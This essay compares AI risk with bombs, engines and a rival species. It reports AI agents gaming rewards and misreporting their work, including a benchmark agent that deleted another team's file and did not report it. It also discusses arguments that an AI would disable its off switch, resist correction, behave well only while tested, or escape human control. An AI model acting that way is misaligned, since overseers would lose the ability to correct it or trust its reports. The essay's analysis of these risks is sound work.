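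The model needed 60 hours and about $100,000 in usage costs. Its attack effectively halved the strength of HAWK's keys, measured in bits. Each extra bit doubles an attacker's work, so a key with 128 bits of strength takes about 18 billion billion times as much work to break as one with 64. The attack hurt nobody because HAWK was not yet in use, and PostQuantum.com reported that the designers withdrew HAWK the next day.

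Codes already in use had weaknesses too. On 2 December 2026 the US government announced that AI companies had made discoveries affecting the security of some of them, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AI Discoveries Prompt Urgent Call to Strengthen Encryption*. A few days later Anthropic and OpenAI said that they had separately found weaknesses in cryptography that protects the internet. The National Security Agency advised switching immediately to codes that resist quantum computers. HAWK was one such code, so the replacements need careful checking as well.

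Ordinary software has similar problems. An estimated 70 per cent of websites use the programming language PHP. In October 2026 its maintainers issued emergency fixes for two critical flaws, which security researchers had found in audits using OpenAI and Google models, according to The Next Web. Word had leaked early, and many people feared that attackers with AI would strike before sites could be fixed. TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026) lists the BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, among the organisations that temporarily limited access to their sites. Five days after the fixes came out, attackers had broken into decoy servers that a researcher had left vulnerable on purpose, but SC Media UK found no reports of mass exploitation.

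So far this looks like a success for the defenders, because AI helped them find flaws that criminals might otherwise have found first. But a published fix also shows attackers where to look, so the faster AI finds flaws, the more often website owners have to rush to install fixes before attackers exploit them. Five days is also too short to be sure the danger has passed.

### Observed harm and demonstrated ability

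HAWK shows what AI can do, but it is not an example of harm. Many discussions of AI misuse confuse capability with harm. The *International AI Safety Report* (2026), which more than a hundred experts produced under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, separates them fairly carefully. It covers evidence published before December 2025, so it predates HAWK and the PHP flaws.

The best-documented harms are crimes that existed before AI, such as fraud, blackmail and fake sexual images of real people. Nobody has good figures on how common the AI versions are. Since April 2025 the FBI has recorded campaigns in which criminals imitate the voices of senior American officials to get into people's accounts, according to *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) by the World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in Beijing. Before Ireland's 2025 presidential election, a fake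 video showed one candidate, Catherine Connolly, withdrawing from the race.

Criminals and groups linked to governments also use AI in real cyberattacks. PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026) notes that ready-made AI attack tools are on sale. In one competition, an AI agent found 77 per cent of the vulnerabilities in real software. But the *International AI Safety Report* leaves open whether AI will help attackers or defenders more, and the fact that criminals use AI doesn't show how much damage it adds.

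Almost all the evidence on AI and biological weapons is about what models can do. The best models approach or exceed experts on several tests that resemble the relevant laboratory and planning work. In 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because their tests couldn't rule out that the models would help novices. Controlled studies suggest that AI helps substantially more than the internet alone, but the studies have been small, and researchers disagree about whether AI mainly helps novices or experts. *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, from Harvard's Belfer Center, treats such an attack as a credible danger that still lies in the future.

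By the mid-1990s, the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had more than 10,000 recruits, some of them trained scientists, and leaders who wanted to bring about the apocalypse. It released chemical and biological weapons several times, but it killed dozens of people rather than millions. A very capable AI adviser could have helped it kill far more if it failed because its scientists weren't good enough, but would have helped less if the obstacle was the practical skill and equipment needed to make and use such weapons. We can't find out which explanation is right by testing what a model knows.

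The premise that AI makes expertise cheap is therefore well supported for computer security and plausible for biology. But a bill of $100,000 would still deter most vandals, though not a criminal gang or a government, and even at that price the model worked with a researcher.

### Is there a recipe for ruin?

Nobody knows of a recipe for ruin yet. Nielsen thinks someone will probably find one if science continues under present institutions, and that superintelligence would make that happen sooner. His main reason is that nature has surprised experts before. Admiral William Leahy, who had taught physics and chemistry, told President Truman that the atomic bomb would "never go off", adding that he spoke as an expert in explosives.

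This is evidence that experts can miss a danger, but not that this one exists. Nielsen admits he is relying partly on intuition. He suspects physicists and chemists have a better sense than economists of how much power lies hidden in matter, which would explain why many economists are unimpressed. He may be right, but people who have spent years studying dangerous reactions may also overestimate how many are left to find.

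Nielsen gives three reasons why a more detailed argument is hard to make. If people can already describe a danger, discovering it doesn't take superhuman intelligence. A convincing warning would probably lead people to prevent the disaster. And people who can think of a detailed route to extinction are understandably reluctant to publish it. These are good reasons not to demand a detailed account, but they also make the premise almost impossible to refute, which is a reason to be wary of giving it a high probability.

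In *Which Future?*, Nielsen (2026) asks how vulnerable the world is at a given time, which is a more useful way to think about the problem. In 1900 the great powers could do terrible damage but couldn't threaten humanity's existence. By 1960 they plausibly could, at enormous expense. Nielsen thinks bioengineering has now brought "world-changing destruction" within reach of smaller groups. The world's vulnerability also depends on what people invent first. A germ that would devastate one population might hardly affect another that already had immunity.

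Scientists sometimes notice a danger early enough to avoid it. In 2024 a group warned that immune systems might fail to recognise "mirror" bacteria, whose molecules would be mirror images of natural ones. The group included researchers who had been working towards making such bacteria, and several of them publicly gave up the work. One reader of Nielsen's talk hopefully concluded that superintelligence could be even better at predicting such dangers, and that developers could train it not to create technologies that institutions can't handle. Such training would help if every developer did it.

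### Safe matches

Nielsen doubts that every developer would align its AI systems. He compares aligning a single system to making matches safe. People protect themselves from fire with fire-resistant materials, smoke alarms, building codes and fire brigades, not by designing a match that can't burn the wrong thing. By one estimate he cites, fire cost the United States about $328 billion in 2014, and about $273 billion of this was the cost of protection rather than losses.

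We can expect systems without limits partly because many customers have legitimate uses for them. The developers of one biological AI model left viruses that infect humans out of its training data. But gene therapy developers use modified versions of such viruses to carry genes into patients' cells, so somebody will have a good commercial reason to put the data back. Armies may also want models with fewer restrictions. Researchers have cheaply removed the safeguards from language models whose weights anyone can download.

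The premise is right about existing models, but it leaves out the value of a head start. If the leading companies restrict a new ability and let defenders use it first, defenders have some months to prepare before the downloadable models catch up. That was plenty of time to fix PHP, but it is far too little to improve the ventilation of every public building, which is one possible protection against new germs.

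Some of Nielsen's critics hope for a superintelligence so capable and well aligned that it could protect humanity permanently, which patchy defences can't do. It could stop anyone from starting a fire, which would address the point about matches. But whoever controlled it would have more power than any government in history, and nobody could easily correct a mistake in its design.

### Can institutions keep up?

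Nielsen writes that the "best skeptical response" to his argument is that institutions adapt. Even if a dangerous germ is possible and some AI systems will help make it, society has other defences. Companies can screen orders for synthetic DNA, governments can control laboratory equipment, and the police and intelligence services can look for plots, all with help from AI. People have usually allowed innovation and dealt with problems as they came up. Nielsen acknowledges that for every disaster like asbestos or leaded petrol, existing institutions largely overcame the early problems of thousands of other inventions.

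He expects this to keep working in the short term, but he worries that superintelligence might discover threats ten or a hundred times faster, while society could still build most defences only as fast as its institutions work. Companies also have weaker reasons to prevent some harms than others. Airlines lose customers and money after a crash, and deaths per passenger have fallen about fiftyfold in fifty years. An AI company that might take credit for a new drug is unlikely to take responsibility when someone else builds on its methods to make a poison.

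The events of 2026 mostly support the sceptics, at least for software. HAWK's designers responded within a day, and website owners seem to have got through the PHP emergency without a disaster. In both cases the people who could fix the problem were easy to identify, had strong reasons to act, and could send out a correction almost for free.

A pandemic would be a much harder test. Researchers produced the first covid vaccines unusually fast, in less than a year, but well over a million people had died by the time most countries began using them. Nielsen hasn't shown that AI will cause a disaster too large to learn from, but the sceptics can't rule that out by citing technologies whose first accidents were small.

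### Pools of power

David Chapman, a writer and former AI researcher, also thinks the usual debate pays too much attention to the machines' minds. In the book *Better without AI*, Chapman argues that the danger lies in large, unchecked pools of power, whether people or machines use them. A nuclear arsenal is one such pool. Millions of websites with the same security flaw are a less obvious one, because anyone who discovers the flaw can take control of them all.

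Chapman argues that greater intelligence doesn't automatically bring greater power. He says humans were no more powerful than chimpanzees for hundreds of thousands of years, and pulled ahead only a few thousand years ago, when they began to accumulate useful technologies, without having become innately cleverer. His date is too late, because humans with stone tools and fire had already settled every continent except Antarctica more than 10,000 years ago. But he is right that what even a brilliant mind can do depends on the tools and systems within its reach.

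This makes the danger easier to study, because engineers can look for a pool of power without knowing who might misuse it. Fixing a website's security flaws protects it from a teenager, a foreign army and a malfunctioning AI agent alike. But AI is itself becoming such a pool. Amodei, who runs one of the companies that would hold much of this power, writes in *The Adolescence of Technology* that humanity is about to receive "almost unimaginable power" and may not be mature enough to use it.

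### Losing influence gradually

AI that replaces people poses a quite different danger, because it could harm them without an attack. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that economies, governments and cultures serve people tolerably well partly because they need people to function. About 60 per cent of American national income has gone to workers for more than a century, and consumer spending accounts for about 70 per cent of the economy. Companies need workers and customers, so they have to pay wages and sell things people want.

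If AI did nearly all the work better and more cheaply, a company that insisted on human staff and human decisions would lose out to one that didn't. Young people would have less reason to train for jobs that might soon vanish, which would make employers even more dependent on AI. A government that got most of its revenue from taxes on AI companies would have less reason to listen to its citizens. These companies could also use their growing wealth to influence politics and public opinion. People could still vote on how to share the profits, but Kulveit and colleagues fear that those votes would gradually matter less.

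In the milder version of this outcome, people could remain rich but lose their influence over what the economy does. In the worst version, AI systems could outbid people for land and energy until many can't afford to live. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies this kind of loss of control as unintentional, with many agents involved and no single defining event.

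Oil-rich countries offer some evidence for the political part of the argument. Many political scientists think that governments funded by oil revenue can ignore their citizens because they don't depend on taxing them. Others dispute how strong the effect is. Norway has remained democratic, but it was a democracy long before it found oil. This suggests that strong institutions can survive when citizens lose economic leverage, at least in a country where most people still have jobs.

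Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises Kulveit and colleagues for describing a society that slides towards disaster with little resistance, as one change reinforces another. Real people organise, strike, vote and sometimes riot. Jedlička adds that people respond to what they expect as well as to what has happened, much as customers can ruin a sound bank by believing it is about to fail. The expectation of superintelligence could therefore cause an upheaval before anyone builds it.

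Kulveit and colleagues do consider whether people would notice and resist, but they think resistance would be difficult because losing economic influence also weakens people in politics and culture. Jedlička is right that their account makes the decline look smoother and more certain than it would be. But strikes work because employers need the strikers, so people whose work is no longer needed might have the most reason to resist and the least leverage. Resistance would be most effective early on, when there would be the least evidence that it was needed.

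There isn't much evidence yet. The *International AI Safety Report* found no effect on overall employment by late 2025, but it did find some signs of falling demand for early-career workers in certain occupations, such as writing. Early studies also suggest that relying on AI can weaken people's critical thinking and make them too willing to accept its answers. These findings fit gradual disempowerment, but they also fit a much less dramatic future in which some jobs change and others disappear.

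### Bomb, engine or neither

The questions about how a technology does harm have quite different answers for these two dangers.

| Question | AI that helps someone to attack | AI that replaces human work |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Someone who wants to do harm | Ordinary use |
| Delay | Hours or days for a cyberattack, longer for a weapon that someone has to build | Years or decades |
| Damage from one event | Mostly money and data so far, possibly millions of lives | Almost none |
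| Who can cause it | Anyone with a capable model and whatever else the attack requires | Millions of firms and customers together |
| Harmful in normal use | No | Possibly |
| Cause visible | The attack usually is, but AI's part in it may not be | Only gradually |
| Can society learn in time | Usually for software, perhaps not for a germ | Only while people still have enough influence to act |

AI that replaces human work resembles the engine in nearly every respect, except that it could leave people less able to demand changes. Engines replaced horses, which could demand nothing, but drivers and their neighbours kept their votes and their value as workers while engines polluted the air, so they could eventually demand cleaner ones.

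AI that helps attackers might, like the bomb, allow one deliberate act to kill a vast number of people, and like the engine, it is in the hands of millions of ordinary users, who mostly have good reasons to want it. The bomb never combined these features because uranium and plutonium were so hard to get. Whether AI will combine them depends on how much of the difficulty of making a terrible weapon comes from a lack of knowledge, and Aum's failure doesn't settle that.

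AI differs from both the bomb and the engine in two ways. The first is that it can help repair the damage it makes possible. For example, models that find a flaw in a website can also help to fix it. How much harm AI does therefore depends a lot on whether attackers or defenders get a new ability first, and on whether the defence can be put in place as quickly as a software update.

The kinds of harm AI can do are still changing, whereas a pistol can no more destroy a city today than it could a century ago. An AI model that is useless to an attacker may have a successor that is useful, and people may not find out until they test it or someone uses it in an attack.

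## What does the comparison with a rival species claim?

An AI system with aims of its own could harm people even if nobody misused it and nobody lost a job to it. People who worry about this often compare AI to a new and more capable species. Few people hate gorillas, but hunting, logging and disease have left both gorilla species critically endangered, and their survival depends mostly on what humans do. Human survival might come to depend on what AI systems do in the same way.

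### From Butler to the gorilla problem

In 1863, four years after Charles Darwin published *On the Origin of Species*, Samuel Butler sent a letter titled *Darwin Among the Machines* to a Christchurch newspaper. Butler was an English sheep farmer in New Zealand who later became a well-known novelist. He argued that people were creating their own successors. By keeping the machines that served them best, they were doing for machines what natural selection does for animals. He expected that humans would eventually be to machines what horses and dogs are to humans.

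The machines in Butler's letter have no ambition or greed, and they treat people kindly because they need people to repair them and build new ones. Humans lose control by becoming dependent on the machines and spending more and more of their lives looking after them, which is closer to gradual disempowerment than to an attack. Butler still ends the letter by calling for the destruction of every machine.

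The mathematician Alan Turing took up Butler's idea in a 1951 lecture. Turing thought that once machines could think, they would soon outstrip "our feeble powers", and that people should expect them to take control at some stage. In a radio talk the same year, he suggested that people might keep machines subservient by turning off the power at strategic moments.

Stuart Russell retells this history in *Human Compatible* (2019) and gives the worry its best-known name, the gorilla problem. About ten million years ago, the ancestors of gorillas accidentally started the line that led to humans. Gorillas now have only the future that humans allow them. The gorilla problem is whether humans can keep their "supremacy and autonomy" in a world with machines much more intelligent than they are.

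A species can survive while depending on a more powerful one. The Virunga mountains had only about 250 mountain gorillas in the early 1980s, but that population has since more than doubled because people decided to protect it. But the gorillas had no part in that decision and could do nothing if people changed their minds.

### The missing premise

Written out in full, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

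1. Humans control other species mainly because humans are more intelligent.
2. AI will become more intelligent than humans.
3. AI will act on aims that conflict with ours.
4. So humans will lose control to AI.

Short versions of the argument often leave out the third premise. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, gives perhaps the shortest in a 2024 essay. The only premise is that advanced AI would be like a second advanced species, more powerful than humans, and the conclusion is "That's scary." Carlsmith grants that this is "very far from airtight" and uses it when he has time for only two sentences.

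Longer versions can have the same gap. AI Impacts' *Second species argument for AI x-risk* (2024), a wiki page that also lists objections, goes from humans' superior abilities to AI's, and then straight to humans losing control. In a 2024 article in the Taipei Times, the economist Edoardo Campanella moves from humans' bigger brains to "a race for control between humans and machines", and only much later mentions why a machine might resist people.

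The gap matters because being at the mercy of someone more capable isn't always bad. A patient under anaesthetic is helpless in front of a surgeon who knows far more about medicine, but usually ends up better off because the surgeon wants the patient to recover.

Russell goes beyond the gorilla problem and argues that better AI might be bad because it is difficult to give a machine the right objective. He looks for such a reason because, he writes, if people had only their unease about cleverer machines to go on, the only plausible response would be to ban the development of human-level AI, which he thinks would be very hard.

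The researcher Richard Ngo, who named the "second species" argument in *AGI safety from first principles* (2020), divides the missing premise into two claims, that AI systems will be autonomous agents pursuing large-scale goals and that those goals will conflict with ours. Ngo was most confident that AI would become much more intelligent than humans and least confident that it would pursue large-scale goals. AI agents have since become common, but they mostly do jobs their users give them.

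### Is it intelligence that gives humans control?

AI Impacts points out that elephants are much more intelligent than moths but don't seem to dominate them. Chapman argues that humans owe much of their power to the tools they have accumulated.

The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich accept that intelligence explains human dominance, but they emphasise collective intelligence, the ability of people to learn from each other and work together. Humans and their livestock now make up more than 96 per cent of the total weight of mammals, according to Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*

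This improves the first premise more than it refutes it. Cooperation is still a weakness for AI, since teams of AI agents did worse than a single coordinator in the experiments by Paliskara and colleagues. But AI systems get from their training text most of the culture that humans took tens of thousands of years to build up, and developers can pass on what one version of a model learns to the next.

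Ngo adds that humans succeeded partly because of a "relentless drive to survive and thrive". If so, the history of humans and gorillas doesn't show what something intelligent would do without that drive.

### Can anything be "smarter than humans"?

In *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, the psychologist Steven Pinker objects to treating intelligence as a single substance that animals have a little of, humans more and AI more still. He describes it as a collection of gadgets for different problems, so a computer that can simulate the climate may be useless at making friends. Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of *Wired*, has gone further and called "smarter than humans" a meaningless concept.

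In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* (2019), Russell replies that chimpanzees probably have better short-term memories than humans. By Kelly's reasoning, it would then be meaningless to call humans smarter than chimpanzees, yet humans still have power over them. To take control from people, an AI system would only have to be better than them at the skills that matter for control, such as planning, persuasion and inventing technology.

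Pinker also argued in 2019 that AI was limited to narrow problems that required no abstract or step-by-step reasoning. That was a reasonable description then, but it is no longer true of models that do research mathematics and find flaws in cryptography. Their abilities are still uneven, and nobody knows whether they will soon exceed humans in all the ways that matter for control. Even so, the second premise looks much stronger than it did in 2019.

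### Thermostats and ghosts

Venkatesh Rao, who compared AI's harms to those of small arms, thinks much of this debate is nonsense. In his 2022 essay *Beyond Hyperanthropomorphism*, he argues that people take vague words about the human mind, such as "intelligence" and "intention", imagine a "super" version of each, and attach it to software. Seeing more moves ahead makes a program better at the board game Go, but Rao doesn't count that as a step towards a godlike mind, since even a printed bus timetable arguably "thinks" a thousand moves ahead.

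Rao argues that such words make sense only if there is something it is like to be the system, meaning that it has experiences. A system might come to have experiences by having a body, or at least a place in the world from which it can tell itself apart from everything else. Rao thinks text from the internet can't provide this because it is a "junk-heap" of other people's sensations and descriptions. Rao considers AI that deserves its own category of fear about as likely as ghosts being real, and expects ordinary engineering to deal with the remaining risks.

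The warning about extrapolation is a good one for anyone who treats a test score as a measure of general intelligence. But a system doesn't need experiences to be dangerous. A chess program beats people whether or not it feels anything. Rao accepts that a thermostat has a simple kind of intention, because it acts to keep a room at a set temperature. In the same modest sense, an AI agent that tries different methods until its code passes a test has a more complicated intention. If that agent acted towards the wrong outcome, it could do damage without experiencing anything.

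The models Rao discussed mostly produced text or pictures. Developers have since trained agents by letting them take actions on computers and see the results, which is somewhat closer to the contact with a world that Rao asked for.

### Why would a machine want power?

Pinker's main objection is to the third premise. He defines intelligence as the ability to find new ways to reach a goal, and argues that "being smart is not the same as wanting something." Human intelligence comes with urges to beat rivals and gather resources because it evolved through competition, but nobody has to build those urges into a machine.

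This is a fair criticism of some versions of the comparison. For example, AI Impacts quotes Sam Altman as saying that two species that both want to be dominant are going to have conflict. That is probably true, but applying it to AI assumes that AI would want to be dominant.

Russell agrees that intelligence and goals are separate. Making a self-driving car a better driver won't make it start refusing to go to certain addresses. But he replies that a machine doesn't need a survival instinct to avoid being switched off. If a machine's only goal is to fetch coffee and it is intelligent enough, it will work out that it can't fetch coffee when it is off, so it has a reason to disable the switch. Money would also help with many goals. Researchers use the term "instrumental convergence" for the way very different final goals lead to the same intermediate ones.

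The reply answers Pinker's point about evolution, but a machine may have a reason to do something and still not do it. It might care about coffee only until noon, or its goal might include stopping when told. Boudry argues in *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026) that instrumental convergence depends on contested assumptions about how thinking relates to motivation. Elsewhere he points out that chess computers have become far better than any human without becoming harder to control. This is weak evidence, because a chess computer can only move pieces. An agent that can send emails, spend money and edit files has many more ways to get round its user.

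Russell's argument applies best to a machine that pursues one fixed goal without limit. Language models are trained on a mixture of tasks, so it isn't obvious that they work this way. Experiments can test whether they still protect themselves or evade instructions.

### Midas and the burning boat

A harmful goal could come from a badly chosen instruction. King Midas asked that everything he touched turn to gold, and starved because this included his food. In Russell's modern version, people ask a superintelligent system to cure cancer as quickly as possible. It gives everyone tumours because that is the fastest way to run medical trials.

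Pinker calls such stories self-refuting because they require people clever enough to build an all-powerful machine but foolish enough not to test it, and a machine brilliant enough to rewire brains but too stupid to understand what people meant. Responding to a similar objection from the roboticist Rodney Brooks, Russell says the machine might know that it was causing problems for people but not count them as problems itself.

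Language models have made it less plausible that an AI would cause harm, as in the Midas story, by misunderstanding what people want. Any leading chatbot can explain why nobody should give people tumours to test a cancer drug. But a system can describe what people want without acting on it, much as a confidence trickster can understand a victim well and still cheat them.

In *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear* (2025), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark gives a real example of a badly chosen objective. In 2016 he worked at OpenAI, where researchers had trained an AI agent to play a boat-racing game. The agent learned to score more points by circling in the middle of the course and hitting the same targets repeatedly. Its boat crashed into walls and caught fire, and it never finished the race. The researchers wanted a good race but had rewarded points. Clark sees little difference between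 this agent and a language model that developers reward for seeming helpful.

### Apes did not design humans

AI developers, at least roughly, choose what their systems will want, test them for kindness and discard the ones that fail, whereas gorillas' ancestors did none of this with early humans. Carlsmith concedes the point about the similar comparison with aliens, noting that "we get to build the aliens in question." Language models also learn from human writing, which covers loyalty and compassion in great detail, though it covers cruelty and fraud too.

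This is the most important difference between the two cases because it affects whether the newcomer's aims will conflict with ours. We therefore can't judge from the fate of gorillas alone how likely a conflict with AI is. We need evidence about what training does to AI systems.

Clark replies that AI is "more akin to something grown than something made". Developers choose the conditions, run the training and then test the result to find out what they have. They have much more influence over a model's aims than gorillas had over humans, but much less than a watchmaker has over a watch.

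An AI system's pleasant manner doesn't show that its developers have succeeded. Carlsmith tells the story of Timothy Treadwell, who spent thirteen summers among grizzly bears in Alaska, petting and talking to them. In 2003 a bear killed and ate Treadwell and his girlfriend. A man who helped clean up the site thought Treadwell had treated the bears like people in bear costumes. Carlsmith warns that AI systems are more confusing than bears because developers train them to seem human, and the systems could have their own incentives to seem more human than they are.

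Carlsmith doesn't want people to think of AI only as a threat, because a new mind might also deserve curiosity, respect and perhaps moral concern. Anyone who takes the species comparison seriously has to ask how people should treat the new species as well as how it might treat them.

### Could people switch it off?

Even if AI had aims that conflicted with ours, humans would lose control only if they couldn't stop it. Pinker thinks a hostile AI would be an "impotent brain in a vat" unless people helped it, since it would need them to build its chips, power stations and robots. But people are already giving AI agents access to bank accounts, email and company software, because an agent without access isn't much use. They could help a hostile system this way without knowing it was hostile.

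Turing's suggestion of turning off the power has a similar weakness. Nick Bostrom has asked why chimpanzees or Neanderthals never flicked the off switch on humanity. He answers that humans can anticipate threats and plan around them, and that a superintelligent system could do so better. This argument is persuasive for a system far more capable than people, but not for one only slightly better at some things. Ngo expects the outcome to depend on how fast AI develops, how well people can see what it is doing, what limits they put on it and how well they cooperate politically.

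People can take the argument seriously without being sure of every step. Ngo borrows an illustration from Russell, in which we learn from a message from space that aliens will land within the next century. We might doubt that the message was real or that the aliens were hostile, but it would be odd not to prepare.

### Competition as selection

Conflicting aims could also arise without a mistaken instruction or a machine that reasons its way to self-preservation. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that competition could select for selfish AI even if nobody designs it to be selfish. Natural selection can act on things that aren't alive. By a standard definition from the biologist Richard Lewontin, it requires only that individuals vary, some variants survive and multiply more than others, and descendants resemble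 their ancestors. AI systems seem to meet all three conditions.

Suppose one AI agent in a thousand tends to take more access than its user intended. Because such agents get more done, companies copy them 10 per cent more than other agents in each generation. After 73 generations they would outnumber the rest. If developers look for this habit and remove 5 per cent of the agents that have it in each generation, those agents would still outnumber the rest, but only after about 157 generations. If developers remove 20 per cent, the agents would gradually die out. To stop them from spreading, developers would have to remove more than about 9 per cent in each generation.

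Hendrycks expects competitive pressure to overwhelm safety measures. Boudry and Friederich expect developers to keep selecting for helpfulness and obedience, because customers and regulators want them. They compare this to animal breeding, where the fittest animals are those that suit the breeder. AI development also involves large, planned changes, and companies borrow ideas from each other, whereas natural selection mostly works through small, unplanned changes within a line of descent.

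Hendrycks uses "selfish" in a very broad sense. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which he co-wrote, counts an AI system as selfish if it leaves many people jobless, even if it has no concept of a human. By that definition, the tractors that replaced horses were selfish too. Such harm could be serious, but it is structural, like the harm from the combustion engine, and it doesn't show that AI would have aims or resist correction. For AI to develop those traits, selection would have to favour systems that evaded people's attempts to control them.

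### Dogs and killer bees

Domesticated animals are the best case for optimism, because they show that selection can make another species friendlier. In 1959 Soviet scientists started breeding foxes only for tameness, and within a few generations some were wagging their tails and seeking out people. Dogs have teeth that can kill, but they have lived in people's homes for thousands of years.

But breeders don't always get what they want. People who bred pugs for flat faces also got dogs that struggle to breathe. And a sufficiently capable AI system might work out that it is being tested and behave well until the test is over, which a fox can't do.

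Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry raise a more basic problem in a paper that Boudry discusses in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* Farmers mostly select animals for traits such as milk or fur, which don't affect who is in charge. AI developers select for cognitive ability, so they are closing the mental gap that lets breeders control what they breed. Boudry answers that greater ability doesn't bring a desire to escape. He is right, but a more able system that did have that desire would be harder to stop.

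Both sides agree that AI systems would be dangerous if they "went feral", which means reproducing without human control. Honeybees are an example of this danger. In 1956 a scientist in Brazil imported African bees to breed a variety better suited to the tropics. Some swarms escaped the next year and interbred with local bees, and their aggressive descendants reached Texas in 1990. They have killed perhaps a thousand people, which is far from a catastrophe for humanity, but nobody has been able to get rid of them.

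### Companies

A large company is in some ways already a superhuman agent. It can design an airliner, which no single person could, and it can outlive its founders. Its aims also differ from the public's, as the makers of leaded petrol showed. If capable agents with conflicting aims always took control, companies should have done so by now.

The East India Company began as a group of London merchants, but by the early nineteenth century it ruled much of India with a private army of about 200,000 men. The people it had conquered could not restrain it, but the British government gradually tightened its control over the company and took over its territories in 1858, after a major rebellion. Indians then came under the British government's rule instead of gaining their freedom.

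Companies are easier to restrain than a rival species would be, because they consist of people. Employees can resign, strike or pass documents to a newspaper, and directors can go to prison. A company also can't make decisions much faster than its staff can think. AI systems might have none of these limits. But they run on computers that companies and governments own, so the owners' aims matter as well as the systems'.

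### Viruses

Smallpox has no intelligence, yet it killed roughly 300 million people in the twentieth century. A virus only has to make copies of itself, some of which spread better than others. An AI program that could copy itself and change might therefore become dangerous long before it was smarter than people, so not every version of the threat depends on the second premise.

Attempts to destroy such a program could make the problem worse. Antibiotics kill susceptible bacteria and leave resistant ones to multiply. Similarly, Müller and colleagues expect imperfect controls on evolving AI to favour the programs that escape them. In a computer simulation called Tierra, small programs competing for memory and processing time evolved into parasites that relied on other programs' code to copy themselves.

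Boudry thinks a long contest is more likely than the end of the world. People have fought computer viruses for decades without a truly catastrophic outcome, and friendly AI systems could help hunt down feral ones. He adds that parasites rarely drive their hosts to extinction. But a parasitic fungus that people have spread around the world has probably wiped out dozens of species of frogs and other amphibians, which had no defence against it.

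Humans eradicated smallpox partly because the virus couldn't plan ways to avoid the vaccine or hide from health workers. An intelligent opponent could do both, so intelligence still matters a great deal, even if an opponent can be dangerous without it.

| Case | More capable than the species or people it affects? | What shaped its behaviour? | What does it need to multiply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans among gorillas | Yes | Natural selection and culture | Nothing from gorillas |
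| Dogs | No | Mostly human breeders | Other dogs |
| Companies | In many ways | Owners, managers, markets and laws | People |
| Viruses | No | Natural selection | A host's cells |
| AI in late 2026 | In some ways | Training that developers only partly understand | Computers, which people own |

### What a bomb or an engine can't do

Some writers think that comparing AI to an earlier technology can't replace comparing it to a rival species. The historian Yuval Noah Harari argues that an atomic bomb can't decide whom to kill or invent a more powerful bomb, whereas AI can make decisions and come up with new ideas. This difference is real, and it matters more as AI does more of the work in AI research. But an AI system that picks a target or designs a weapon because an officer told it to is still serving the officer's aims. Harari's argument shows that AI can do work that only people used to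 do, but not whether it would do that work for its own purposes.

An engine also doesn't try to get round attempts to correct it, such as the fitting of a catalytic converter. In 2015, however, American regulators revealed that Volkswagen's diesel cars had been programmed by engineers to detect emissions tests and pollute less during them. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. The worry about AI is that a system could learn during training to cheat on tests in the same way, without anybody intending it.

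Clark made the most vivid case for the species comparison in a speech in October 2025. He recalled being afraid as a child of shapes in his dark bedroom, then turning on the light and finding a pile of clothes or a lampshade. With AI, he said, people turn on the light and find "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine." He was struck by signs that the models recognised their own situation, which he compared to a hammer coming off the production line and saying it was a hammer. Clark says his argument doesn't depend on whether AI is conscious, and he is optimistic that people can learn to live with AI.

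The word "creature" would be justified for an AI system whose behaviour adapts to people's efforts to control it. Being hard to predict isn't enough, since the weather is too. Engineers usually assume that a crack in a bridge won't become harder to find because inspectors are looking for it. If an AI system could make its faults harder to find in response to inspection, people would have to treat it more as a bank treats a possible thief.

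A dishonest employee also adapts to inspection, and comparing AI to one lets us draw on what people already know about dealing with such employees. Banks require two signatures, rotate staff and send in auditors without warning. These methods work partly because the auditors are about as clever as the thieves. Gorillas can't check on humans in this way, and the species comparison is most useful for thinking about AI systems that have become too capable for people to check.

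## Do today's AI systems behave like tools or like agents with their own aims?

If AI is an ordinary technology, its faults should serve no aim, and repairs should last, as they do when a mechanic replaces a worn brake. If it is more like a rival species, its faults should serve some aim, turn up again in new settings and change when people try to correct them.

An AI system can misbehave in pursuit of an aim even if it has no aims of its own. An agent that cheats to finish a job, for example, is still trying to do what its user asked, but by means the user wouldn't accept. So it matters whose aim the misbehaviour serves, as well as how often it happens.

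### How often agents cheat

Reward hacking means getting a good score on a task without doing the work the score is supposed to measure. The security startup Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026, and it includes a test of how often agents do this in ordinary jobs. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments and that each model attempts every variant five times. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and did not report it.

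| Model | Developer | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 models | Google | 8.0% to 19.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Four models with downloadable weights | Various | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

With so few scenarios, the figures are imprecise, and the true rate for Claude Opus 5.5 could plausibly be anywhere from 1.2 to 7.8 per cent. But that uncertainty is far too small to explain the gap between 4 and 50 per cent. Intelligence alone does not seem to explain it either, because GPT-6.2 Astra is among the most capable models and cheats least. The choices that developers make in training therefore probably matter a great deal.

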